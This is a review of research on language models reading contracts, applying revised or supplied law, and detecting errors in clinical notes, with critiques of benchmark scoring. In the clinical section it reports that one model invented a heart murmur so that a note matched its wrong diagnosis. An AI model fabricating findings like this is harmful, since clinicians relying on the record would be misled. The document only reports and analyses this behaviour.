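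Bao and colleagues show that two frontier models can follow nested negations in rules that were not contracts, when the prompt stated every relevant rule and no usual deal suggested a different answer. A contract reviewer also has to find the relevant passages and avoid assuming that they have their usual effect, so the result doesn't show that the models will follow nested negations in a 60-page agreement.

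### Defined terms

A definition can change what a familiar word means throughout a document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a real distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. To decide whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that is not in the exhibit, a reader has to recognise that the capitalised word is a defined term, find the definition, follow it to the exhibit and apply the narrower meaning to the reporting duty. GPT-5.6-terra answered this question correctly only when given the definition.

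The mistake is understandable because nothing in the reporting clause suggests that the word has a narrow meaning. It matters in practice because many review systems first search a contract and give the model only the passages that look relevant, which may not include the definition. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets included the necessary definition.

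They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, which let them control whether a word kept its usual meaning. Without definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when they had redefined a common word, 12.7% when they had invented the word and 4.2% when the word had its usual meaning. Invented words caused fewer errors than redefined ones, so unfamiliar vocabulary was not the models' main difficulty. The results are consistent with a model falling back on the ordinary meaning of a word it knows.

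No reader could be sure of these answers without the definition, but a careful one might notice that it was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly gave no warning that it was. It got 229 of the 761 invented-vocabulary questions wrong on the first attempt, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On redefined common words, its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who checked only the answers the model seemed unsure about would miss many of these errors.

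Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to write its own definition first raised accuracy only to 71%. These definitions fixed 86 errors but introduced 79, presumably because they again described the term's usual meaning.

In the real contracts, supplying the correct definition fixed only about half of the errors. Faulty answer keys, which a model had drafted, may be part of the reason. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the source, both supported the key on only 13. Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra got 13.2% of the contract questions wrong without definitions, but some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct. The invented vocabularies are better evidence, because both checking models supported the key on 18 of the 20 questions they checked.

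### Cross-references

Clause 9 of an invented sales contract reads, "Subject to clause 14, Supplier shall replace defective goods free of charge." Clause 14 reads, "Clause 9 does not apply to goods sold at a discount." To apply clause 9, a reader has to check clause 14 and then find out whether the goods were sold at a discount. Clause 9 looks like an ordinary warranty, and a reader who treats it as one will wrongly conclude that buyers of discounted goods are entitled to free replacements.

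Some contract terms refer to outside documents. If a contract requires goods to meet an industry body's safety rules but gives no date, the parties may have meant the rules as they stood at signing or as later revised. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the contract incorporates later revisions by default, especially where the parties know that the standards change. The paper cites a 2006 decision under New York law that supports this default and a drafting manual that supports the opposite one. A model can read the sentence correctly and still need to know the law, and a test that accepts only one answer would treat a disputed point as settled.

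In *COMPACT*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the answer depends on several clauses. They used GPT-4o to map how clauses in 633 contracts define, limit or conflict with one another, and then to write 4,700 scenarios. The model being tested must decide whether each scenario complies with the clauses, breaches them or falls outside them. Some scenarios describe a breach with a reasonable-sounding excuse, and others describe compliant conduct that looks suspicious, so a superficial reading suggests the wrong answer.

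Five small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) scored 34% to 57%; guessing would score about 33%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 39% when it saw the scenarios without the clauses, so the scenarios alone revealed little about the answers, unlike many of the dispute descriptions in the masked-term experiments. A legal expert who reviewed 50 scenarios agreed with 46 of the labels.

After training on similar scenarios, the small models scored 74% to 79%. They may have learned how to follow connections between clauses, or what GPT-4o's scenarios are like. On the older non-disclosure agreements, their accuracy changed by between −4 and +12 percentage points, which suggests that much of the improvement did not carry over. The best trained model reached 64% on those agreements, below the 67% that Koreeda and Manning got by always choosing the most common label, although the two scores may be calculated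 slightly differently.

### Contradictions

Two clauses can each be clear and still be incompatible. One test document in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) is a software agreement in which one clause sends all disputes to arbitration and another gives a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Both are familiar types of clause, so a reader who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. To find the problem, the reader has to compare them, see that a dispute about termination falls under both, and check whether the contract specifies which prevails.

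Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long documents. In a follow-up test on two of them, a fund prospectus and a specification for clinical software, Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the contradictions when it read the whole document. A system that split the sections among five copies of the model and combined their reports found 15%. The drop comes from how the system divides the work, so it would occur even if the model understood every clause it read.

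At least one of the planted contradictions is debatable. It pairs a cap on compensation in one section with an uncapped exception for data breaches in another, which many lawyers would read as an ordinary exception to the cap.

Fukui also tested clean versions of the documents. When the system split documents up, Anthropic's newer models missed fewer contradictions than its older ones but also reported more false ones. This is a sign of response bias, a tendency to give the same verdict whatever the document contains, which can make a model look good at finding errors.

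It is also the most likely explanation for the best-known result from CLAUSE, a large benchmark of edited contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a model to make 23,955 edits, from which it produced about 7,500 flawed contracts. The edits introduce vague wording, omit something, use terms inconsistently, break the structure or cross-references, or create a direct inconsistency. Each of these five types has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, making ten kinds of edit.

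In the benchmark's three tasks, a model says whether a contract contains any discrepancy, classifies the discrepancy as internal or legal, and finds and explains the faulty passage. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now well behind the strongest models.

They ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first on the yes-or-no task because it had the highest F1, at about 0.64 on commercial contracts. Its recall was about 92%, but its accuracy was only about 48%. The reported scores imply that about half of the contracts were unedited originals, in which case accuracy is roughly the average of recall and specificity. For edits that introduced legally problematic ambiguity, this gives

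48.1 ≈ (91.8 + specificity) ÷ 2

and so a specificity of about 4% to 5%. The model flagged 92% of the edited contracts and roughly 95% of the originals. A program that always answered "yes" would have had an accuracy of about 50% and an F1 of about 0.66, beating the top-ranked model on both.

By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 48% of the edited contracts and 82% of the originals. Poor reading alone should not make a model flag the originals more often, so there may be a problem with the test or its scoring.

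The originals are real contracts, and real contracts contain vague wording and inconsistent terms, so some of the "false alarms" may be correct answers when the question is whether there are *any* discrepancies. The models' yes-or-no verdicts did not separate edited contracts from unedited ones. Even a "yes" on an edited contract doesn't establish that the model noticed the edit, because it may refer to something else in the contract.

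The edits are also open to question. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, and a Gemini model filtered them for quality. One legal expert confirmed that the kinds of edit were realistic, but the three people who checked individual edits were specialists in natural language processing, not lawyers. They accepted 98.6% of the edits, with a kappa of at least 0.97 between any two of them. This shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, but they may not have been qualified to judge whether an edit broke a statute. The size of the check is also unclear, because Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe 13,275 edits as a 25% sample, but that is more than half of the 23,955 edits in the finished benchmark.

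The explanation task comes closer to testing comprehension, because the model has to identify the passage and what is wrong with it. The explanations were readable but often left out what made the passage a problem. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the tested models, graded them out of 5, and mostly gave about 4 for clarity but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. When an edit conflicted with the law, the tested models named the correct law less than 14% of the time.

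### Silence

A missing clause can matter as much as one that is present. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a construction dispute in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). As a result, the builder was liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee. A reader needs to know what contracts of this type usually contain to notice such a gap, so comparing the contract with a template is useful. The reader must then work out how the gap affects the contract at hand.

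The effect of a missing term depends on what the term would have done. If a life-insurance policy has no clause allowing loans, the policyholder has no contractual right to one. If it has no exclusion for deaths involving alcohol, the insurer has to pay when the policyholder dies driving drunk.

Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026), in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, tested models on ten synthetic life-insurance contracts and 58 scenarios. For each contract and scenario, the model had to answer "covered", "denied" or "not applicable", where the last mostly meant that the contract had no clause governing the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 88% of the time, ChatGPT-5.3 73% and Gemini 3 65%. Together they made 430 errors, and the five commonest types were:

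| Correct answer | Models' answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Denied | 207 |
| Not applicable | Covered | 126 |
| Covered | Denied | 30 |
| Covered | Not applicable | 30 |
| Denied | Covered | 23 |

Almost half of the errors came from treating a missing term as a refusal. For example, one policy had no clause on loans, and all three models answered that the policy denied loans, citing the missing clause. Mridul and colleagues suggest that the models were applying a different decision logic from the benchmark's, rather than missing any text.

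A policyholder who only wants to know whether the policy helps can treat "denied" and "not applicable" as the same answer, as Mridul and colleagues do when they define a gap in cover. Counting them as one answer reduces the listed errors from 416 to 209. It also removes the other 14 errors, which must be "denied" answered as "not applicable" because that is the only remaining combination. Overall accuracy then rises from 75% to 88%. The distinction still matters to someone negotiating a contract, since a missing clause may be easier to add than an express ban is to remove.

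The 126 cases in which models found cover that did not exist are more serious. One scenario concerned a loan on a joint policy, and only one of the ten contracts was a joint policy. ChatGPT-5.3 marked nearly all ten as covering the scenario, apparently because they all paid a death benefit. That looks more like form-matching than the earlier loan example does, because the model relied on a feature that all life insurance shares and overlooked whether the policy was joint.

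Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In the drunk-driving scenario, the beneficiary claims an accidental death benefit. Most of the contracts don't offer one, but the benchmark counts them as covering the claim because they would pay the ordinary death benefit. A model that answered "not applicable" would have been marked wrong for a defensible reading.

### Missed clauses and repairs

A model can also report that a contract has no relevant clause when it does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the rate of false "no related clause" answers was 7.1% for GPT 4.1, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30.6% for one compressed version of the small model Qwen3 8B. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model with a low rate can still make other errors. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly reported that a clause was missing, but its F1 was only 0.188. Letting the standard Qwen3 8B reason before answering cut its rate from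 24.8% to 11.0% but left its F1 almost unchanged.

Newer models still have room to improve on contract tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026), a Thomson Reuters report on its own model, compared ten large models on a group of contract-understanding tasks. Scores ranged from 68% for DeepSeek v4 Pro to 77% for Kimi K3, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 74%. On mathematics, the same ten scored between 86% and 99%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, scored 73% on contracts, close to Opus 4.8 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. These averages do not show whether the errors involved exceptions, definitions or disputed labels.

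Finding a clause and recognising that it harms a client are different skills. On the Japanese contract-review checklists in *XLaw-JP-27B*, Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points, about twice the share that the specialised model covered on the part of the test it had not been trained on. Opus 5.5 also did the grading. A competent lawyer might raise sensible points that are not on the checklists, so 48% does not mean the model missed half of what mattered.

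To repair a clause, a reader must change the part that causes the problem and keep everything else. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) tested whether models could find legally invalid clauses and make them valid with as little change in meaning as possible. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, repaired clauses better than GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. But they were less precise at detection, so a larger share of the clauses they flagged were valid. GPT-5's repairs were about as legally effective as those of Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, but it rewrote much more of each clause. Each unnecessary change could alter a term the parties had agreed on, so someone has to check the repaired clause against the original as well as against the law.

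## Whether models apply the rule supplied or the rule they remember

A reader can understand every clause of a contract and still get its effect wrong, because the effect depends partly on law outside the document. For example, a lease might let the landlord end it "on the minimum notice that statute requires". If the legislature lengthens the notice period, the landlord must give more notice even though the clause's wording is the same. A model trained on leases and commentary written under the old law may still give the old notice period.

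Researchers can test for this by keeping the facts fixed, changing the governing rule and checking whether the model's conclusion follows the new rule. Unlike Arbel and Hoffman's reversed contracts, which changed the document, this test changes only the law that applies to it. Suppose the landlord serves notice on 1 June and tells the tenant to leave on 15 July, 44 days later. The researchers include the statute in the prompt and ask whether the notice is long enough.

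| Rule in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least 30 days' notice | Yes, with 14 days to spare |
| Not less than thirty days' notice | Yes, because only the wording differs |
| At least 60 days' notice | No, it is 16 days short |
| At least 60 days for notices served from 1 July, and 30 days for earlier ones | Yes, because the landlord served it in June |

A model that always answers "yes" gets three of the four right, and only the plain 60-day rule exposes it.

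A wrong answer can have three causes. If the prompt leaves out the statute, the model may lack the current law. If it has both versions, in the prompt or from training, it may select the wrong one, for example by overlooking the July date. Or it may fail to apply a rule that the prompt tells it to apply. Only the third is direct evidence of form-matching, because the model had the right text and based its answer on the type of case instead. Even then, a tester should try several dates and periods in case the model miscounted the days.

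When the prompt doesn't contain the rule, it is hard to tell why a model answered wrongly. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) includes an exam question about a widowed parent who gave one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a business, then died leaving NT$3 million. The official answer is that the son who studied abroad inherits NT$2.25 million, which is the result if the business gift counts as an advance on the inheritance and the study gift does not ((3 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 2.25). Eleven of 13 models answered NT$1.5 million, an even split of the cash. They may not have known the rule, or they may have known it and still split the cash evenly.

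### Revised criminal statutes

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models adapt to revised statutes when they predict a case's outcome from its facts. It divides articles of law into six parts: the person acting, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions, and the sentence. The benchmark covers 31 types of revision, which can widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence.

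Courts may have decided few cases under a newly revised statute, so there is often no reliable answer key. Han and colleagues therefore used metamorphic testing, which edits the input and checks whether the model's output changes, or stays the same, as it logically should. Suppose a law punishes anyone who "sells" a banned drug, and the defendant gave some to a friend. If the legislature adds "or gives away", the predicted outcome should change from acquittal to conviction. If it only adds a second banned drug unrelated to the case, the prediction should stay the same. Some of the benchmark's tests also edit the facts, so the benchmark does not test rule changes alone.

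Han and colleagues tested five models, ranging from older neural networks to large language models. The models were reliable when the prediction should stay the same and much weaker when it should change. The large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the sentence. Every model did better on explicit changes than on implicit ones. In the drug example, an implicit change might replace "sells" with "transfers", which covers gifts without mentioning them. The researchers suggest that the models may rely on matching keywords.

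The good results on unchanged outcomes are weak evidence of comprehension, since a model that ignored the revision would also get those right. The failures fit form-matching better, but there are other possible explanations. Implicit changes require an extra step of inference, so they would be harder even for a model that took the revision into account. The existing prediction models were also not designed for revised statutes, and one trained on judgments under the old law may have had no way to use the new one. *TW-LegalBench* summarises the finding as models falling back on outdated legal concepts from their training, which is plausible, but a prediction that fails to change is not enough to establish the cause.

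### Choosing between two versions

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, so a judge ruling in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply a repealed statute. One exception is where the older law had a gap that the Code fills.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the right version of a rule. It uses 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the older statutes and half under the Code. Each model saw the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to identify the provisions the court had cited. The score is the number of provisions the model got right, in both rule and version, divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. A model that finds every relevant rule but takes them all from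 the Code therefore scores zero on a case decided under the older statutes.

The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their reasoning modes, all nine scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Of each model's errors, 69% to 94% came from citing the Code where an older statute governed, and at most 14% came from the reverse mistake.

Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. All of them scored above 80% on 16 questions about when each version applies. Recognising a provision is easier than recalling it while reading a case, so these quizzes may overstate the knowledge the models could use on a case.

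Testing models with a simple reminder provides better evidence. Huang and colleagues added a hint to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive, without saying which version to choose. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.24 to 0.42 on old-law cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50, depending on the effort setting. The hint did not supply the knowledge behind those gains, so the models must already have had it. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less, rising from about 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.13, so most of its failures remain unexplained.

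More reasoning alone did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.02 to 0.24, but Qwen3-30B's score fell from 0.29 when it answered directly to 0.02 when it reasoned first. With a fuller hint, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B reached 0.45. Its next-word predictions also became less certain around the names of laws and references to their dates, as one would expect if the hint made it revisit a choice it usually makes early.

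A preference for the Code resembles an expectation about what this type of document usually cites, since the Code is the obvious source for a recent civil judgment. But the test did not tell the models to apply a particular version, so they chose the wrong law rather than disregarding a rule they had been given.

### Swapping the text in the prompt

The Thai study *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It built 1,670 items from court decisions and gave models the sections of law that the court had relied on. The prompt contained either the text in force on the day of the decision or today's text, with the same facts and questions.

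One case concerned a woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The 1999 text did not include siblings among the heirs, and the court refused the claim in 2014. A 2015 amendment added siblings. The same model answered that the sister could not inherit when given the older text and that she could when given the newer one. Its second answer was wrong for a 2014 case but followed the rule it had been given.

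The main experiment used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar examiners' rubric, which caps an answer with the wrong verdict at 4. The table shows how much the average score fell when the prompt contained today's text.

| What happened to the law after the decision | Items | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
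| Amendment changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amendment changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Legislature repealed the section | 424 | 0.79 |

Even small edits lowered scores when they changed the rule, while large edits that changed only the wording had almost no effect. One amendment to the divorce law replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" and left the equal division of property intact. An amendment to the bankruptcy law replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a buyer's protection under section 114. A model that looked only at a section's topic would not produce this difference in scores. The repealed sections are less informative because today's law has no text to replace them, so the models were missing a rule rather than reading a different one.

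The verdicts changed much less than one might expect. On amended sections, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time with the old text and 57.6% with the new. If the whole difference came from the items where the rule changed, agreement on those fell by about three percentage points. Most of the amendments may have altered the reasoning without reversing the outcome. The models may also have often kept a verdict they would have reached from the facts alone. Akarajaradwong and colleagues graded every answer against the court's decision, with no key for what the new text would require, so their scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

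Only three of the 13 models, the two Gemma 4 models and Muse Glimmer 30B, could recall much Thai law without the text, so the others had little remembered law to use in place of it. The scores of Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer changed the most on amended sections, so their memory did not stop them from using the text they were given.

The strongest models, which remember far more, were not included in the swap. On a separate 500-item test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 without any legal text, higher than any of the open-weight models scored when given the court's sections. Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore be a better subject for testing whether a model applies a supplied rule or the one it remembers. Frontier models can follow artificial rules with nested exceptions, but those rules had no familiar version that could interfere.

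### Relevant and irrelevant changes

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Chinese criminal cases, although it changes the facts rather than the statute. It combines relevant and irrelevant edits to catch models that always or never change their answers. A relevant edit might turn an intentional act into a negligent one, and an irrelevant edit might add a misleading reference to a law that doesn't apply.

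They measured change alignment, the share of relevant edits after which the model's answer changes, and invariance, the share of irrelevant edits after which it stays the same. If a model changes its answer with probability *p* regardless of the edit, its change alignment is *p* and its invariance is 1 − *p*. These add up to 100%, so only a higher total shows that a model distinguishes the two kinds of edit.

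| | Changes when it should | Stays the same when it should | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 with LexGuard | 84% | 26% | 110% |

LexGuard, the researchers' own system, has two copies of the model argue for the prosecution and the defence, then checks their arguments with a logic program. Without LexGuard, GPT-5.2 changed its answer more often after irrelevant edits than after relevant ones, so its 74% on one half of the test would be misleading without the result from the other half.

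The comparison is uneven because the irrelevant edits were deliberate attempts to mislead the model, while the relevant ones were ordinary changes of fact. GPT-5.2 might have changed its answers much less under a plain paraphrase. The invariance measure also counts any difference in the answer as a change, even though a model may list slightly different statutes when it reads the same case twice. Change alignment, on the other hand, can overstate performance because it counts any new answer as a success, even a wrong one. The researchers therefore separately scored whether the chosen statutes were correct, and GPT-5.2 got 0.69.

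They also looked at groups of similar offences, such as theft and fraud. When at least one offence in a group applied, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right statutes 59% of the time. It left out an applicable statute in 39% of these cases and chose a similar but wrong one in 6%. If superficial resemblance were the main problem, one would expect the model to choose similar but wrong statutes more often.

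### New names and new cases

Other experiments count against the idea that models only recognise legal material they have seen before. Arvin (*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, 2025) used 5,314 passages from US judicial opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage omitted the holding, a summary of what the earlier case decided, and the model chose it from five options. Arvin then had GPT-4o-mini replace the case names and citations with invented ones while leaving the legal reasoning unchanged.

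After the prompts were edited, GPT-4o's average F1 across the five answer positions fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. The model therefore probably did not depend mainly on recognising case names. But the edits typically changed only about 10% of the prompt, so it could still have recognised the rest of a memorised passage. Arvin does not call the result conclusive.

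A model could also have matched the topic of the passage to the topic of the answer. In one question that all eight tested models got right, the passage was about the Coast Guard searching vessels, and only one option mentioned searches on the high seas. Replacing the names affects neither the reasoning nor the topic, so a model that matched topics would still pass. To test whether the models followed the reasoning, someone would have to reverse a step in it and see whether they chose a different holding.

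In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) varied whether an act violated a rule's wording, its purpose or both. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A noisy pet dog violates both the wording and the purpose, a well-behaved guide dog violates only the wording, and a squawking parrot defeats only the purpose. The researchers asked 115 people and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whether someone had broken the rule. Half of the test used published cases, and the other half used cases written after the models' training had ended.

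Wording and purpose both affected the judgements of all four models, as they did people's judgements. On the new cases, people gave slightly less weight to the wording, which the researchers had not expected, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Memorised answers to the published cases can't explain this. Nor can always answering "broken" when a rule bans dogs, since the judgements varied with the facts. Further experiments brought the total to 13 models, and wording and purpose still affected the judgements after changes to the instructions and the rating scale.

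A model can agree with people and still be legally wrong, especially in the guide dog case, where the rule's wording and purpose conflict. The new cases also reused the same four everyday rules, about dogs, vehicles, shoes and hunting. So Nunes and colleagues found good evidence that models can apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar facts, but they did not test a rule that contradicts the familiar one, such as a restaurant policy that welcomes pets and bans guide dogs.

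## Clinical notes: finding the suspect sentence but misjudging it

In the legal tests, a model had to apply a rule to a set of facts. Someone who checks a clinical note for errors has to judge whether a diagnosis or treatment fits the facts recorded in the note. Knowing how notes usually look is enough to find the sentence that gives the diagnosis, but not to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

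One test note describes a 23-year-old man who collapsed while pitching a baseball game. The examination found a double beat at the tip of the heart and no murmur. The note's diagnosis is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the mismatch, since aortic stenosis usually causes a murmur, but instead of correcting the diagnosis, it changed the note to report a murmur. The edited note read like a typical case of aortic stenosis but contained an invented finding.

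### How researchers plant the errors

The baseball note comes from *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), the first public benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes. The benchmark has 3,848 texts, each with one error or none. The errors concern the diagnosis, the next step in care, the treatment, the choice of drug or the organism causing an infection.

Most of the texts (3,360) come from multiple-choice questions in medical board exams. Annotators took the description of the patient and added one of the answer options as a sentence, such as "Methotrexate is given." Each faulty note uses a wrong option and is paired with a correct note that uses the right one. The annotators wrote versions with the answer in the middle and at the end and picked among them at random, so the two notes may differ in where the sentence appears as well as in the answer it gives.

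The other 488 texts are real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Medical students altered 244 of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader can find it from the note alone. The altered notes are not paired with their correct versions, and the remaining 244 notes count as correct because nobody planted an error in them. Grattan and colleagues found that real notes often contain copied mistakes, so some "false alarms" on these 244 may be justified.

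The exam notes have debatable answers too. In one, a pale, tired woman with heartburn and a low blood count has a test for hidden blood in the stool. According to the answer key, her doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy instead. Two doctors took the same test as the models, and neither found this error. One marked the note as correct, and the other thought the patient needed an HPV test.

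Later benchmarks extend the method to other languages. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) pairs a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams with a screened set of 458 MEDEC notes. *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises the field's dependence on MEDEC, which covers only one language and a narrow range of errors. MedErrBench has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, according to *MedGuards* (2026).

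### Scoring the twins together

Models with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. On the MEDEC test notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a note contained an error 70% of the time, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did so 67% of the time. Ben Abacha and colleagues' results for each error type imply that o1-preview caught 95% of the errors but also flagged 62% of the correct notes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 63% and wrongly flagged 22%.

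The both-correct rate (BCR) is the share of pairs in which a model flags the faulty note and clears its twin. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, brought it to clinical notes from other areas of language research. The model judges each note separately and never sees the two side by side. Each pair then falls into one of four cells:

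| | Clears the correct note | Flags the correct note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the faulty note | Both right | Flags both | Sensitivity |
| Clears the faulty note | Clears both | Both wrong | 1 − sensitivity |
| Total | Specificity | 1 − specificity | 100% |

The BCR is the "both right" cell. That cell is part of the top row, which adds up to the sensitivity, and part of the left column, which adds up to the specificity. It can't be larger than either total, so

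BCR ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity.

If the verdicts on twin notes were independent of each other, the BCR would equal sensitivity × specificity. Someone who tossed a coin for every note would flag half of the faulty notes and clear half of the correct ones, giving a BCR of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

The table also gives a lower limit. Sensitivity is "both right" plus "flags both", and 1 − specificity is "both wrong" plus "flags both". Subtracting one from the other gives

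both right − both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Since the "both wrong" rate can't be negative, the BCR is at least sensitivity + specificity − 1. A model with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity therefore has a BCR between 40% and 60%, or 48% if its verdicts are independent.

A model that reports an error in every note has a recall of 1 and, because half of the notes in a set of pairs are faulty, a precision of ½. Its F1 is 2 × ½ × 1 ÷ (½ + 1) = ⅔, which looks respectable, but its specificity is zero, so its BCR is also zero.

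### Fifteen open models

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of them specialised for medicine. They used 286 pairs from MEDEC's exam notes, 104 English and 100 Chinese pairs from MedErrBench, and 190 Japanese pairs from MedRECT. MEDEC doesn't label which notes form a pair, so they matched notes by shared words. They ran each model on every test four times, with a neutral or a cautious prompt and with or without random sampling of its words.

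All but two of the 15 models had an average BCR below 25%, the exceptions being Qwen 3-32B (28.0%) and UltraMedical 70B (25.7%). The table gives results for seven models. The last column comes from the subtraction above and is approximate, because the published sensitivities and specificities include some notes without a twin.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both right (BCR) | Both wrong |
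|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28% | about 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 74% | 26% | about 5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64% | 51% | 20% | about 5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85% | 21% | 10% | about 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 11% | 7% | about 7% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 5% | about 3% |

Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as below the level of random pairwise discrimination, which understates what some of them can do. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards. MedGemma 27B got 23% right and only about 6% backwards, so it could tell the two members of a pair apart to some extent. Mistral 7B got as many backwards as right, so its results give no evidence that it could.

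The scores are low mainly because the models usually gave both twins the same verdict, as MedGemma 27B did in about 70% of pairs. In all 60 combinations of model and test set, the BCR was lower than the product of sensitivity and specificity, on average by about a quarter. The twins share nearly all of their text, so matching verdicts aren't surprising, but they still count against the models because the one sentence that differs should have changed the verdict.

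F1 ranked the models very differently from BCR. The three models with the highest F1 on MEDEC, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, had the three lowest BCRs, between 4.5% and 5.9%. In 32 of the 60 combinations, F1 was at least 0.6 while BCR was below 25%. The two rankings were closer on the English part of MedErrBench, where two of the top three models by F1 were also in the top three by BCR.

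Whether a model flagged too many notes or too few depended on the test set. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 78% of the English notes in MedErrBench and 41% of the Chinese ones, although half of the notes in each set contain an error. Zhang and Beheshti also point to Qwen 3-8B, which flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. This example is weaker because 64% of the Japanese notes contain an error. The sets may also differ in ways other than language.

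With the cautious prompt, which told models to prefer "no error" when a note was ambiguous, seven of the models went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one test set. Llama 3.1-70B's BCR on the English MedErrBench pairs ranged from 9% to 45% across the four set-ups. Its medical knowledge was the same each time, so a low BCR can reflect a badly placed threshold for flagging errors as well as poor judgement.

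### Quoting the right sentence

Because the prompt required models to quote the words they flagged as wrong, Zhang and Beheshti could check where each model located the error. For pairs in which a model had flagged both notes, they checked whether its quotations matched the planted sentence in the faulty note and the corresponding sentence in the correct one. In their example, a model reports an error in both notes, quoting the sentence that names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection in one and the sentence that names *Haemophilus influenzae* in the other.

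On MEDEC, the models quoted the relevant sentence in both notes in an average of 38% of these pairs (range 26% to 49%). They quoted it in at least the faulty note in about 70%. Picking a sentence at random would succeed about 13% of the time. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models could find the relevant evidence but could not judge it.

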